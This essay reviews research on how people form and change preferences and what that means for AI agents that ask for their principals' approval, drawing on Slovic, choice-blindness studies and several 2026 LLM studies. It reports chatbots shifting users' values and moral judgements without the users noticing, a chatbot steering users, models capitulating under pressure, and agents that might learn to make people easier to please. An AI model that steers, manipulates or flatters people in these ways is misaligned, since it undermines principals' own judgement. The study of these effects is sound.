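*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a manager who says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. If the agent fills in a default, it makes a decision that belonged to the manager. The paper recommends that the agent name the action and its main details when it seeks approval, because people tend to click through a vague "are you sure?" It also argues that an organisation should decide in advance which actions need approval, so that approval doesn't depend on how the model interprets a request. *Proactive Service Agents* treats "assist" as a separate option, in which the agent offers information or a draft that the user can reject.

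In the payment example, the agent can read the logs, add the check for an earlier charge and tell the owner why it did so. The logs may also show customers who paid but never got a confirmation. Refunding them might be right, but the owner didn't ask for it and might prefer to send the goods. The agent could list the customers and amounts, and ask the owner whether to refund them or complete their orders.

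## Goals that form or change during questioning

The shop owner may never have thought about what to do for customers who paid but got no confirmation. When the agent asks, the owner has to decide on the spot. The owner could easily say yes to either "Shall I refund these customers?" or "Shall I send these orders?" The agent would then have a clear instruction, but nothing in it would show that a different question might have led to a different answer.

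In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of decision research, Slovic argues that people often construct preferences when asked for them instead of reporting ones they already had. He has in mind important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery.

### Two questions, two preferences

If people simply reported existing preferences, two equivalent ways of asking should give the same answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as:

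- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. Students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. A student who preferred the safe bet should have asked more for it, but 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

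Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried asking what people would pay to buy each bet, and ran a version in which 14 students played for real money:

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot | Chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% | 12.7% |
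| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

They showed that careless answers alone could not produce this pattern. They proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the chances of winning.

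Preferences can also reverse in choices that don't involve gambles. In a problem Slovic describes, one road safety programme saved more lives than another but cost more per life saved. When people had to choose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An agent that asks a principal for a budget could therefore reach a different conclusion about the principal's priorities than one that offers two plans.

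### Defending a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave mistaken reasons for their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people will also give reasons for choices they never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

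Participants noticed 13% of the 354 face swaps at once. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*.

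Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people can change their political views after wrongly coming to believe that they gave a different answer earlier. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the change was still present about a week later and was most prominent in people who had been free to explain the false answer at length.

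This is a problem for an agent that checks its notes by reading them back. If it wrongly tells the shop owner, "You said you'd rather send the orders," the owner may accept this, explain why it makes sense, and end up believing it. An analyst's false suggestion can similarly distort a customer's memory of a fact.

### Preferences that hold steady

People may have little reason to remember which photograph of a stranger they picked, because the choice doesn't commit them to anything. They are better at catching changes to opinions they care about. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people answered a political survey and then had to explain some of their answers, three of which the researchers had reversed. They corrected 58.4% of the reversed answers, more often when their original view was extreme.

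Better procedures can also make answers more consistent. Preference reversals were less common in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with buying prices. According to Slovic, replacing cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners reduced reversals from 41% to 24%, probably because a price is easier to relate to a cash prize than to a dinner. Economists who doubted the effect tried stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Others eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

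Those markets show that people can learn to give consistent answers, but not that those answers reflect what they had wanted all along, since a penalty for inconsistency gives people a reason to settle on something. There is a strong case, though, that people already have preferences about familiar choices. A traveller who has taken hundreds of trains probably knows whether they mind changing trains, and the wording of a question won't alter that much. The same traveller may never have considered how much they would pay for an extra hour at home, and might give one answer when asked for a price and another when asked to choose between two trains.

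### Helping someone find out what they want

People who can't yet say what they want may still recognise it when they see it. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool built on this idea, gives the example of a writer who doesn't think to ask for a less deferential message until the tool offers that as a setting.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, trained models to help people in this position. Their simulated user has a tree of preferences, from general to specific. Someone who wants a poem might start knowing only that it should include an animal. Below that is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors". The user can ask only for preferences they have already discovered, and can discover a preference only after the one above it.

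The assistant can reveal the next preference by asking about it specifically or by writing something that satisfies it. If it writes about a dog, for example, the user may realise that they want a pet. Near misses also count towards a discovery, because people sometimes learn what they want by seeing what they don't. If Iₜ is the set of preferences discovered by turn *t*, the reward for a reply is:

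(number in Iₜ₊₁ − number in Iₜ) − min(λ × max(0, length − τ), 1)

The assistant earns one point for each new discovery and loses up to one point for a long reply. The penalty starts when the reply exceeds τ tokens, and λ sets how fast it grows.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of preferences discovered after five turns, excluding those that every model or no model found. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B scored 35% without training, 39% with an instruction to help users discover their intent, and 45% after the full training. Llama-3.1-8B improved in creative writing and drawing but not in technical writing. CollabLLM, which had learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, did slightly worse than the untrained Llama on all three tasks. The test's design partly explains that result, because the simulated user could not answer a question like "What kind of pet?" before discovering the answer,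 although some real people could.

The researchers also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model led the untrained one by one person. People who used the trained model also finished sooner. Some found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", while one said it "anticipated what I was thinking".

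This last comment may mean that the model found a preference the writer already had. The choice blindness experiments suggest that a writer might say the same about an idea that came from the model. Kim and colleagues' simulation can't distinguish these two possibilities because the tree fixes the user's preferences in advance, so the assistant can't lead the user to want anything new. They acknowledge this and say an assistant would have more influence over someone who started with no direction.

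They also checked the 75 conversations with real people and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. This supports their assumption that people mostly refine what they want as they go. It is weaker evidence about whether the assistant influenced them, because someone who starts with no preference and adopts the assistant's would not count as a reversal.

### Keeping up with a change of mind

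Even when a principal says plainly that a goal has changed, the agent may not act on it correctly. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested this by turning single requests with known answers into conversations. Someone looking for a restaurant, for example, might go through three kinds of change:

1. **Reveal:** they add a detail, such as being vegan.
2. **Revise:** they change a detail, such as looking in Brooklyn instead of anywhere in New York.
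3. **Switch:** they move to a related task, such as booking a table.

The researchers worked backwards from the original request, so that the user always ended up wanting exactly what it had asked for. They could then mark the final answer in the usual way. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice. These are the success rates for some of the models, first with the original request and then with the conversation:

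| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 67% | 50% → 33% | 84% → 0% |

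The mathematics results are the most informative, because the problems were easy enough that models otherwise almost never failed them. The software results are less clear. There were only 50 problems, so GPT-5.5's decline amounts to three of them. Several agents also scored zero after using up their tool calls, mostly on searching the code.

Tack and colleagues call switching tasks the hardest kind of change. This was true for mathematics and database queries, but in search GPT-5.5 did worse when the user revealed details gradually (46%) than when the user switched tasks (62%).

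Models struggle partly because they lose track of the current goal. After two switches in a mathematics conversation, GPT-5.1 could state the user's current goal 82% of the time, compared with 96% after two revisions. When the researchers restated the correct goal to GPT-5.5 at every turn, its success rate on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, but this was still below the 80% it achieved with a single request, apparently because earlier parts of the conversation still interfered.

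These users announced each change clearly, and nothing the agent did affected what they wanted. Real principals can be harder to follow because they may change their minds without saying so, or in response to something the agent showed them.

### How the questioner shapes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic ended their real-money experiment by using increasingly forceful arguments to press 11 students to resolve their reversals. In the transcript of one interview, a student preferred a safe bet to a long shot but had priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein asked whether this bothered him, then whether she could persuade him that it was irrational. Finally she walked him through a series of trades. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. This would leave him with no bet and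 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades.

He saw the point and laughed, but still preferred the safe bet and didn't think 399 was a fair price for the long shot. Six of the other students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the trades. Their new answers would look the same whether they had worked out what they really wanted or just given in to a determined researcher.

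An interviewer can also influence people without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice about three real dilemmas and complete a values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

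Compared with people who read the list, those who talked to any of the three chatbots gave more weight to personal interests, especially their own success, and less to social ones. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much they shifted. The study had no group that talked to a human, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Participants were also advising strangers instead of making their own decisions. But even a brief shift could matter a lot if the principal accepts a job or approves a payment before it fades.

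Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes of conversation with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks. Neutral conversations had no effect, yet people found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. A principal may therefore not know that they are being steered. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a trial where people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, emotional support from the AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

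People often resist being steered. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the chatbot steered the user in 18.3% of conversational turns and tried but failed in another 24.6%, so more than half of its attempts failed. But rejecting a suggestion is easier than noticing a missing option. For example, an agent that asks the shop owner to choose between refunds and sending the orders has already ruled out letting each customer decide.

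A model that agrees too readily causes the opposite problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had models choose the better of two AI replies and then pressed them to change their choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, though many of the models were small and all are now fairly old. Ferrari and colleagues' analyst pointed out that a physician's example contradicted the aim the two had agreed on. An interviewer with this tendency to give in would probably have accepted both and moved on.

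### Which answer counts

If answers depend on the question and can change during the conversation, it isn't obvious which answer expresses the principal's true goal. An agent could go by the first answer, the answer after reflection, or the outcome the principal later endorses.

One standard is to favor the principal's first answer, because the agent has had the least influence on it. An interviewer following this standard would ask an open question before mentioning any options, and keep the principal's exact words alongside any summary. This works well for requirements the principal already has but hasn't mentioned. When people construct preferences on the spot, however, it makes the result depend too much on which question came first. It would also have held the physician to his first aim of reducing visits to dermatologists.

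An interviewer who wants a considered answer needs to ask in at least two ways, point out any conflict between the answers, explain what each option would lead to and allow time to think, all without saying which answer to give up. Slovic quotes advice that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that doctors help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, but without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for this.

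Explaining a mistaken view at length can strengthen it, as happened with the false survey answers. Reflection also may not produce a single answer. Lichtenstein's student thought about his two bets for half an hour and said that lowering his price would only make him "look rational". An interviewer can test an answer by changing the order of the options or asking again the next day.

Later endorsement takes account of things nobody could have known beforehand, such as what it is like to live with the result. The interviewer would have to return later with a record of the alternatives and ask the principal whether one would have been better. Asking only whether the principal is happy isn't enough, because people tend to grow fond of what they think they chose. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people came to like even arbitrarily selected options more, but only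 if they believed the choice was their own. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* warns that some older evidence for this effect could be a statistical artefact, which blind-choice experiments are designed to avoid.

Repeatedly accepting a choice isn't reliable evidence that a person endorses it. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a traveller who agrees to use a less convenient airport if it saves $100. An agent might save this as a default, and the traveller might keep accepting it even after an easier journey to the airport has come to matter more than the money. An agent trained to maximise later approval could also learn to make people easier to please. Endorsement also comes too late to guide an irreversible action, though it can improve the next decision.

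Considered answers seem the best guide for decisions that are important or hard to undo, while a first answer is usually good enough for the rest. The shop owner's decision involves other people's money, so it deserves some thought. The agent could start by asking what the owner wants to happen to these customers, then set out the cost of refunding them, sending the goods or letting them choose. If the owner's answer then changes, the agent should point this out and let the owner decide between the two. When the next batch of payments fails, the agent could ask whether the owner was happy with the last outcome before doing the same again.
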